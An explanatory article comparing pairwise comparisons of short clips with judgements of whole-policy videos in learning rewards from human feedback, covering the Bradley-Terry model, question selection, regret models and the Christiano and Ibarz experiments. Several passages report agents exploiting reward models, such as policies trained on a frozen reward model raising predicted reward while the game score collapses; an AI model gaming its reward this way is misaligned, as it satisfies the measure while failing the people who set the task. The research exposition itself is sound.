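# Human feedback on videos of a policy's behaviour, compared with pairwise comparisons of short clips

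## What the viewer sees and what the viewer is asked

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step, an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network, is its policy, and one run of the policy from start to end is a rollout. A reward function gives each step a number, and training adjusts the policy to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. The reward function therefore determines what the agent learns to do. In classical reinforcement learning, an engineer has to write this function in advance.

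For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well without satisfying the designer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, which creates more loopholes because an agent can collect rewards for things that usually accompany success without ever succeeding.

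A person could instead demonstrate the task and let software infer the reward from the demonstration. This fails when the person cannot perform the task, and few people can control a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it is hard to train a system this way to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

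Recognising good behaviour is much easier than writing a reward for it. Christiano and colleagues used feedback from people who watched a simulated one-legged robot's attempts to teach it to do backflips, because they saw no clear way to write a reward for the movement. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) set the task of "making a humanoid jump like a real human" in *ICPL*. This has no obvious measure either, but a viewer who sees two jumps can usually say which looks more natural.

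A viewer cannot replace the reward function, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience and somebody would have to score all of it. The usual solution is to fit a reward function, typically a neural network, to a small number of human answers. This reward model then scores every step, including the great majority that no person watched. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

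### The pairwise loop

The standard procedure runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, software cuts short clips from the resulting rollouts and sends them to a person in pairs. The third refits the reward model to the answers collected so far. Each refit changes what the policy learns, and the policy's new behaviour supplies new clips.

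Christiano and colleagues took their first clips from a randomly initialised network, which moves more or less aimlessly. In the simulated robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage, as did the first 500 in the Atari video games. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on, but kept asking because an improving policy reaches situations about which the early answers give little information.

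The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the Atari games. The two clips in a pair generally begin in different situations, so one robot may already be lying on the ground when its clip starts. To account for this, the paid contractors had written instructions to "select the one in which better things happen", to count only events they saw in the clip, and, in the games, to ignore how the agent had got into its position, such as whether it had more lives left. They also had to play each game for five minutes first, because a newcomer often cannot tell from a short clip what the game is about.

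Software also selects the pairs that people compare. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different random resamples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and the method made results worse in some tasks.

The viewer can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The software stores each of the first three as a pair of weights that sum to one: (1, 0) for left, (0, 1) for right and (½, ½) for a tie. A tie therefore counts as evidence that the clips deserve about the same total reward, while the software discards any pair marked "can't tell". Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat a single "not sure" option as a tie, and that Verma and co-workers left out the tie option because they considered real ties too rare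 to matter.

### From an answer to a reward

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to answers. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $R_L$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of the left clip and $R_R$ for the same sum over the right clip. The predicted probability that the viewer prefers the left clip is

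$$P(L) = \frac{e^{R_L}}{e^{R_L} + e^{R_R}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_L - R_R)}}$$

and $P(R) = 1 - P(L)$. Only the difference between the sums matters. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training then looks for the rewards under which the recorded answers would have been least surprising. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, where $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$ are the stored weights and the sum runs over all recorded pairs:

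$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_L \log P(L) + \mu_R \log P(R) \,\right]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each clip has three steps. The current reward model gives the left clip rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, a total of 1.5, and the right clip 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0, a total of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the viewer answers "left" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the viewer answers "left", this pair adds 0.31 to the loss. A tie adds 0.81. If the viewer answers "right", the pair adds 1.31, and training then lowers the predicted rewards on the left and raises those on the right. If the totals move to 0.9 and 1.1, the probability of "right" rises to 0.55 and the loss on this pair drops to 0.60. Training does this for hundreds or thousands of pairs at once, so the final rewards are a compromise among all the answers.

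The formula uses only each clip's total reward, so the answer "right" pushes down the rewards for all three steps of the left clip alike, even if the viewer in the example disliked only a stumble in the second step. The reward model can isolate the stumble only if similar steps appear in other pairs alongside different steps. The answers also don't determine the overall level of the rewards. When both clips have the same number of steps, adding 5 to the reward for every step changes neither the difference between the totals nor the probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

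The formula also assumes that a viewer judges a clip by roughly adding up how good each moment is, with no extra weight on the beginning or end. For some tasks, the researchers told contractors how to weigh the moments together. In one, a robot arm had to stay close to a target, and contractors were told to rate a clip where the arm was near for a while and far for a while below one where it stayed at a middling distance throughout. Answers collected under such instructions reflect the researchers' idea of the task as well as the viewer's own judgment.

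People also press the wrong key, even when one clip is clearly better. The plain formula assumes that such errors vanish as the choice becomes more obvious, so if the rejected clip leads by 10 points, that one answer adds about 10 to the loss, and training will distort other rewards to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the viewer answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, so it can never fall below 5%, and no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss. In the three-step example, the probability falls only from 0.73 to 0.71.

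### The whole-policy loop

A different procedure revises the reward function directly, without a reward model. Software fully trains a separate policy on each of several candidate reward functions, then renders a video of each policy's behaviour. A person watches and judges the videos, and these judgements guide the writing of a new batch of reward functions. The cycle repeats until a policy is good enough or the budget runs out.

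This became practical when language models became able to write usable code. In ICPL, Yu and colleagues' system, a language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code and writes six reward functions as short programs. After training, a person picks the best and worst of the six videos. The programs behind those two videos go back into the model's prompt, with a log of how each program's terms behaved during training, and the model writes six more. Yu and colleagues ran five such rounds.

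In the pairwise loop, the viewer sees fragments of a policy that is still learning, and the answer adjusts the rewards assigned to individual steps. In the whole-policy loop, the viewer sees a policy that has finished training on a reward function, and the answer applies to the entire program that defines that function. The viewer does not say which line of the program made the robot limp, so the language model has to infer it by comparing the good program with the bad one, using its prior knowledge of robots and walking. Clips are a by-product of training that has to happen anyway, while each policy video in a new batch requires its own training run.

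### Three separate choices

The clips in a pairwise comparison are themselves videos, and a person can compare two whole-policy videos in the same way, although discussions of human feedback often treat "pairwise comparison" and "watching videos" as opposites. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions along which feedback can vary, offers a more useful description. It describes a piece of feedback as having a target, which is the behaviour the feedback concerns, and measured values, which are what the interface records from the person. A further step translates these into a form that can update a reward model. A designer therefore has to choose how much behaviour to show, what to ask about it, and what to do with the answer. The first two choices together make up the query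 format.

A viewer can be shown a single step, a clip or a whole rollout. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, longer recordings give the viewer context and cover more behaviour per answer, but make it harder to work out which part of the behaviour led to the judgement. Very short ones make this easy but are tedious to judge. Guan and co-workers tried a compromise by asking about single steps but grouping the questions by episode so that the viewer kept the context.

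Researchers disagreed from the beginning about how long a run the expert should judge. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a complete policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A demonstration in their maze task lasted 2,000 steps. They were interested in swarms of small robots, where an expert can't demonstrate what each robot should do. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked only whether the new run was better than the best so far, which yields one bit per answer, and chose each new policy so that the answer would be informative. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) argued that judging whole runs is too demanding for the expert. They used pairs of short runs from the same starting state, usually 10 steps long, or 300 steps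 in a bicycle simulator, where that took a few seconds. These experiments don't show which length suits people, because a program supplied the expert's answers in all three papers.

Christiano and colleagues adopted the short format without the common starting state, and had real people compare the clips. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the whole-run studies of Akrour's group, using less than ten times the human time. The figure for human time in the Akrour studies is partly hypothetical, because their 2012 experiments involved no human viewers. Akrour and colleagues had themselves noted, as a weakness of whole runs, that an expert may like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it.

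**What to ask.** A choice between two items is the most common question, but the same recordings can support many others:

- A *ranking* or a best-and-worst pick covers several items at once. It carries more information than a single choice and takes more mental effort. It also breaks down into pairwise choices: Yu and colleagues count a best-and-worst pick among six videos as nine comparisons, five to find the best and four to find the worst.
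- A *score* concerns one item alone. The viewer needs no second recording, but has to keep a private standard steady from one recording to the next.
- A *comment* in ordinary language can say what was wrong and suggest a remedy.
- A *marked moment* ties the judgement to a point in time. The viewer may flag where an agent makes progress or slips back, cut a recording into good and bad stretches, or draw a curve of the reward with the mouse while the video plays.

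Comparisons give people a built-in reference point, which makes their answers more consistent. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that each answer conveys little information and that the two recordings have to be comparable. Where starting conditions differ widely between rollouts, marks within a single recording may be easier to give.

**What the answer does.** An answer can fit a reward model, or it can select and revise reward code. The form of the question does not decide this. "This one is better" adjusts a neural network in the pairwise loop and picks out a program in ICPL. Comments are just as flexible: Sumers and co-workers ran sentiment analysis on what people wrote and used the result to learn about the reward, whereas Ma and co-workers, and separately Xie and co-workers, passed comments to a language model that rewrote the reward code. A score can also serve as the training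 target for a reward model, with no comparison involved. When two feedback systems perform differently, then, the video format is only one of several possible reasons. The systems described so far differ in all three respects:

| System | Behaviour shown | Question | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | One whole run at a time | Where does it rank among earlier runs? | Fits a score for whole runs, which guides the search for new policies |
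| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | One whole run at a time | Is it better than the best so far? | Fits a score for whole runs and picks the next run to show |
| Wilson and colleagues | Two short runs from the same state | Which is closer to the desired behaviour? | Updates an estimate of the desired policy |
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of one to two seconds | Which is better, or is it a tie? | Fits a reward model that scores every step |
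| Yu and colleagues | Six videos of trained policies | Which is best and which is worst? | Selects reward code for a language model to revise |

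## How much one answer can tell

A viewer who names the best and worst of six videos gives more information than one who chooses between two clips. A question with N equally likely answers yields log₂ N bits of information, so a choice between two clips yields at most 1 bit. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to name a best and a worst video out of six, so that answer yields at most 4.9 bits. A full ranking of six videos has 720 possible orders and yields at most 9.5 bits. Per recording watched, the maximum is 0.5 bits for the choice between clips, 0.8 for naming the best and worst, and 1.6 for the full ranking, though a policy video generally takes longer to watch than a clip.

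Yu and colleagues count nine comparisons in such a pick, but it carries about half of the 9 bits that nine independent comparisons could carry. The answers depend on each other, since naming the best video settles all five of its comparisons at once.

These figures are upper limits, because an answer that the reward model could have predicted adds little information. If the model already gives "left" a probability of 90%, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that the information per question tends to fall as learning proceeds, and that comparing a run with itself yields none.

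Mistakes lower the figure further. If 5% of answers are wrong, the minimum under Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, an answer can carry at most 0.71 bits. If 20% are wrong, it can carry at most 0.28. Mistakes also reduce the information in rankings. The 4.6 bits that a full ranking adds to a best-and-worst pick all concern the order of the four middle videos, which usually differ least, so the viewer may be guessing at much of it.

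### Choosing the question

Software can raise the information per answer by choosing which recordings to show. A common criterion is mutual information, or information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the reward function. The software keeps a collection of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each possible pair of recordings it computes

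$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{candidate})$$

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The average runs over the candidates, and it is high when the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the reward function, because the two clips are about equally good.

Suppose "left" has a probability of 95% under half of the candidates and 5% under the other half. Averaged over all the candidates, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, but under any one candidate it has only 0.29 bits, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits. If "left" has a probability of 50% under every candidate, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the expected gain is 0. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the criterion as a balance between how much a correct answer would reveal and how confidently the person can give it.

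An earlier criterion, volume removal, favours questions that should rule out as many candidates as possible, regardless of how hard they are to answer. It can even select two copies of the same run. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared volume removal with information gain, using simulated answers. Information gain led to faster learning in every environment, and an "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

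*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that questions chosen in this way have to be asked one at a time, because each depends on all the earlier answers. Choosing them also requires a sample of plausible reward functions, which is hard to draw when the reward model is a neural network with many parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to draw such samples at scale.

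Knowing the reward function more precisely doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that many different parameter values lead to the same behaviour, so a question can have high mutual information and still be useless for the task. They chose questions whose answers should make the remaining candidate reward functions agree on something that matters, such as how they rank rollouts. They report improvements of up to 85% over choosing questions by mutual information when learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

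The system in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) asks a person to choose between two actions only when the expected improvement in performance passes a threshold. In a driving simulation with a simulated expert, it scored higher than two simpler rules and asked fewer questions. In a user study, people preferred its questions and its driving.

This kind of selection works better for clips than for policy videos. Rejecting a new policy video wastes the training run that produced it, while rejecting an uninformative pair of clips wastes almost nothing. The pairwise loop produces far more clips than anyone can watch, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) shows that software can also search old recordings for informative pairs without running the policy again.

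### Which moment earned the verdict

Suppose a viewer watches two whole rollouts of an office delivery robot. In rollout A, the robot takes the short corridor and bumps into a chair. In rollout B, it takes the long corridor and touches nothing. The viewer prefers B. Two quite different reward functions, with invented numbers, explain this equally well:

| Reward function | Reward for the bump | Reward for the long corridor | Total for A | Total for B | Probability that the viewer prefers B |
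|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump penalty | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Corridor bonus | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0.95 |

A robot trained with the bump penalty would take either corridor and steer around the chairs, while one trained with the corridor bonus would always take the long corridor and ignore the furniture. Credit assignment is the problem of tracing a verdict back to the moments that caused it.

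Short clips help to separate these explanations. Suppose a viewer compares a clip of the bump with a clip of the robot passing a chair cleanly in the same corridor. The viewer has a 95% chance of preferring the clean pass under the bump penalty, and a 50% chance under the corridor bonus. One answer preferring the clean pass therefore favours the bump penalty by a factor of 1.9, and five in a row favour it by a factor of 25. Short clips also reduce the number of step rewards in the sum that each comparison constrains, from 2,000 for two 1,000-step rollouts to 50 for two 25-step clips.

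A comparison of two clips leaves some ambiguity about which steps in them mattered. *PAWS* (2026) reports that a learned model predicts better when it scores whole clips, as it did in training, than when it scores single steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plotted the rewards that a standard method learned for clips of box-close, a simulated task, and found that they barely changed from one step to the next. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferred clip only has to score slightly higher in total, so the reward need not peak at the decisive moment. The 2025 paper addresses this by adding information from expert demonstrations, which software compares with the clips to give more weight to the steps that matter.

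However, longer clips sometimes work better. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) mathematically analyses how clip length affects learning, from feedback on every step to one verdict per episode. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested lengths from 1 to 20 moves in 30 small grid worlds, with a program supplying the answers. When the program preferred the clip with the higher total reward, longer clips led to good policies more often for the same number of answers.

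A longer clip covers more events, and in these worlds that outweighed the difficulty of credit assignment. But the reward functions were simple. The main task had only six weights to learn, so each verdict could depend on only a few things. Reward code with half a dozen terms is similar in this respect, but a neural network has to learn far more to score every posture of a walking robot. The test also held the number of answers constant rather than the viewing time, and a person would need longer to watch 20 moves than one.

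### A video is a sample of a policy

A policy behaves differently from run to run because the starting position varies, the environment may contain chance events, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. A viewer who judges a policy from a video therefore sees only a sample of its behaviour.

Suppose a viewer watches one rollout from each of two policies, one that succeeds in 80% of its rollouts and one that succeeds in 60%. The better policy succeeds while the worse one fails with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In the remaining 56% of cases, both succeed or both fail. Even if the viewer makes no mistakes, this comparison gives only about 0.07 bits of information on which policy is better.

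More rollouts reduce the noise slowly. If two policies succeed 80% and 60% of the time and each is run n times, the observed difference in success rate has mean 0.2 and variance (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n = 0.4/n. By the normal approximation, the worse policy still has a 16% chance of coming out ahead after ten rollouts of each. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 27 rollouts of each, or about 376 if the policies succeed 80% and 75% of the time.

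Luck matters more when the viewer picks the best of six. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time and the other five succeed 60% of the time. A viewer who sees one rollout of each and chooses at random among the successes will pick the best policy 22% of the time, compared with 17% for a blind guess. The answer still looks informative because there are 30 possible combinations of best and worst, but most of that information is about which rollouts happened to go well.

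These calculations assume that each rollout shows only success or failure. Many other qualities vary much less between rollouts. A robot that limps usually limps in every video, so one rollout may be enough to reject its policy. Starting both policies from the same position also removes some of the luck from the comparison.

Viewers are most likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of episodes, someone who watches ten episodes has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing it. They would have to watch about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real policies have had failures that their videos did not show.

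Comparing clips avoids part of this problem because the viewer judges the behaviour on screen, not the policy that produced it. If a clumsy policy makes one graceful movement, "this clip is better" is still a correct answer about that movement. But a reward model can't learn directly about an event that never appears in a clip. If the 1% failure fills one clip's length in a rollout of 40 clips, it appears in one clip in 4,000, and there is about a 61% chance that 1,000 randomly drawn pairs don't include it.

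### What people judge in a clip

The Bradley-Terry calculation from the pairwise loop assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, because it covers only part of a rollout. The partial return doesn't account for whether the clip begins or ends in a good position.

They propose regret as an alternative, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V be the highest total reward still obtainable from a given situation, and R the sum of rewards within the clip. If actions have no random effects,

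$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - [\,R + V(\text{end})\,]$$

Perfect behaviour has zero regret. The probability that a viewer prefers the left clip has the same form as before, but with the right clip's regret minus the left clip's instead of the difference in rewards.

Suppose a robot is five moves from its goal and loses one point per move. In the first clip it takes two moves towards the goal, and in the second it takes two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Moving towards the goal leaves three moves to go, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving away leaves seven, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred, which fits the choice most people would make.

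The models can also predict opposite preferences. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. With invented values, the first car starts in a situation worth 5, receives no reward, and ends in one worth 2. The second starts at 2, loses 1 for the scrape, and ends at 3. The first clip has the higher partial return, 0 against −1, so the partial return model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The first clip's regret is 3 and the second's is 0, so the regret model gives the second a 95% chance.

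To find out which model fits people better, the researchers recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants learned the rewards in dollars: most moves cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on questions about the game and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

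| Model of the viewer | Average loss per answer (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 |

In the fitted model, the position at the end of the clip counted almost as much as the rewards within it (a weight of 0.94, against 1 for the rewards), and the position at the start counted about half as much. People therefore considered where the van was heading, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not make any of the models more accurate.

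The regret model predicts an answer 0.17 bits better than a coin toss, even when the true rewards are known. Part of the shortfall from one bit comes from "same" answers, which no model of this kind can predict better than a coin toss.

The choice of model also affected what the software learned. When the researchers divided the answers into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With larger sets, both models did well. However, with only the 1,437 answers from the first stage of data collection, the policy learned with the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the one learned with the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

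The failure occurred because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of the rewards. In a game that ends at the destination, the wrong level can reverse the goal. The van should hurry if it loses reward with each move, but drive around forever if it gains reward with each move. The researchers fixed this by adding pairs in which the clips ended after different numbers of moves, with a reward of zero after the end. Whole rollouts of different lengths provide this information without special selection.

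The study's results favour regret, but they come from one simple game. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the models' predictions differ, which makes the gap between the models larger than it would be for random pairs. The regret model also assumes that viewers recognise good play, and it is slower to compute because the software must estimate the best achievable result for each reward function it considers.

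*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people answer by regret while the software assumes they answer by partial return. The numbers the software learns as rewards then measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. In theory, a policy that maximises these numbers still acts well in the same environment. But they don't describe how desirable an outcome is, and they may mislead when the environment changes.

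### Training viewers to fit the formula

Researchers can also try to change the answers instead of the formula. Christiano and colleagues told people to count only events seen in the clip, which effectively asks them to judge by partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested such interventions in the delivery game. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards the quantity shown. This is impractical in real use because it requires knowing the reward function in advance.

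Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with ten people per group. The researchers then trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a spaceship game. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no measurable effect on the answers. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people's answers were also already close to the regret model, and fitted it better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

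The mildest intervention changed only the question, and each group had nine people. Compared with asking "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, luck included, but it moved them significantly towards regret instead. The wording of a question can therefore change what an answer means, though not always as intended.

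### Whether longer videos remove the disagreement

Knox and colleagues' two models give identical predictions if two rollouts start in the same situation, run until the task is over and involve no chance events. V(start) is then the same for both rollouts and V(end) is zero, so the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward.

Partial return and regret can disagree again when the robots start from different places. Suppose one robot starts ten moves from its goal and takes ten, while another starts three moves away and takes five. If each move loses one point, the totals are −10 and −5, so partial return favours the second robot, even though it took a detour. Regret favours the first, which has a regret of 0 compared with 2 for the second. A walking robot may have no goal to reach, so its video stops at an arbitrary moment. Whether the robot is about to fall at that moment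 matters less after 30 seconds of walking than after one, because the behaviour in the video makes up more of the total.

Longer videos also don't settle how to treat luck. A viewer who judges outcomes prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, while one who judges decisions may prefer not to buy. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking on average, but would not be if the prize were 9. A viewer who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above the certain 0, and the certain 0 above losing, whichever prize is offered, so the software can't learn from the answers whether to gamble.

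*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole rollouts because summed rewards are a poor model of how people judge short clips. Its experiments simulated the answers, and with whole rollouts the simulation could use total reward without relying on that model. Whole rollouts also made credit assignment harder, which the researchers suspect caused the noise in their results.

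ICPL gives the viewer's choice between whole policies directly to a language model, so it has no formula that assumes the choice reflects partial return or regret. But the choice is still ambiguous. If a viewer picks a robot that started badly and recovered well, the language model can't tell from the choice alone whether the viewer liked the recovery or the final result.

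## Experiments with pairs of short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried the pairwise loop with real people on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers hid each task's reward function from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent did. Most viewers were contractors who didn't know the environments or the algorithm, but one of the researchers compared the clips for two of the robotics tasks. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

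The researchers also ran the tasks with synthetic labels, for which a program uses the known reward function to pick the clip with the higher true reward. If training succeeds with synthetic labels but fails with human ones, the problem probably lies in the human answers rather than the learning method.

### Human answers against synthetic labels

In all eight robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to the results of training with the true reward, although progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the results were slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

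Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers did significantly better than synthetic labels. This was partly because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped it learn. The task's own reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

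The Atari games needed far more human answers, and the researchers collected 5,500 per game. Policies trained on these answers usually did about as well as policies trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they matched policies trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels, or about 3,300. The researchers suggest that human answers were less effective because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and answers arrived in bursts, so many of them concerned the same stage of training.

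In Breakout and Space Invaders, policies trained on error-free synthetic labels improved a great deal but never matched those trained on the true reward. In Enduro, a driving game, the policy trained on contractors' comparisons beat the one that the same algorithm learned from the true reward. An agent that tries random actions in Enduro rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any reward, but the contractors favoured clips that showed any progress towards passing.

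Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so the figures for any one task may partly reflect chance. The overall finding that human answers are somewhat less efficient than synthetic ones is more reliable because it recurs across many tasks.

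The researchers then taught three behaviours that had no reward function, giving the answers themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, also in under an hour. In Enduro, a car learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300 answers, though changes in the background disrupted this. The evidence for these behaviours consists of videos, because there was no reward function to measure them against.

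The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that asking for fewer answers would soon stop saving much money.

### Clip length, scores and timing

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These tests used only synthetic labels, 700 for the robot tasks and 5,000 or 5,500 for the games.

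One test on the robots replaced the clips with single frames. The policies did much worse, and the researchers say they would have needed significantly more single-frame comparisons to get the same results. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, also found that single frames worked less well than clips for a simulated four-legged robot, again using synthetic labels. They suggest that a longer clip gives the reward model more context.

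Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge a clip. Christiano and colleagues observed that with very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, answer time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held, which were one to two seconds long. Shorter clips would have saved little time, and longer ones would have taken more time for the information they provided. The researchers describe these timings only in general terms, without figures for each length. The best length would presumably be longer for harder scenes.

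The researchers also say, again without giving figures, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robots. The accompanying experiment instead tests whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores when both are free of mistakes. A program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict that number. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the numbers were hard to predict. In the games, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better.

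*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a corresponding weakness of comparisons. When a clip worth 10 is compared with a better one, the result is the same whether the better clip is worth 11 or 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if it also happens to receive comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

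The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because it was trained only on clips of the policy's early behaviour. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether a reward model is safe to use on its own after it has received its full set of answers over a successful run. They froze such models and trained new policies on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the policy and reward model together in any of the nine games, and in three it worked much worse. In those three, the policy found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. During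 ordinary training, such behaviour soon appears in new clips, where a viewer can mark it down. The researchers saw lasting exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen.

### Adding demonstrations

A policy can't learn much from comparisons when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games in which rewards are rare, Ibarz and colleagues found that policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress. They therefore had an expert game tester record three to nine episodes of each game, and trained the policy to imitate these demonstrations before the comparisons began.

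The experiments used four budgets, from 1,133 to 6,800 labels. By the researchers' estimate, a person can give 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, so these budgets would take between 1.5 and 9 hours. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and even 20% of them, usually a single episode, made a large difference.

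The demonstrations could also supply labels without a person comparing clips. Software paired early clips of the policy with clips of the expert and marked the expert's as better. This helped in the three games where exploration was hardest, but made results worse in Breakout, where the expert had played badly.

Most of these experiments used synthetic labels, but the researchers also did runs with 3,400 and 6,800 labels from hired contractors. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game. Results were about equal in most games, but human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

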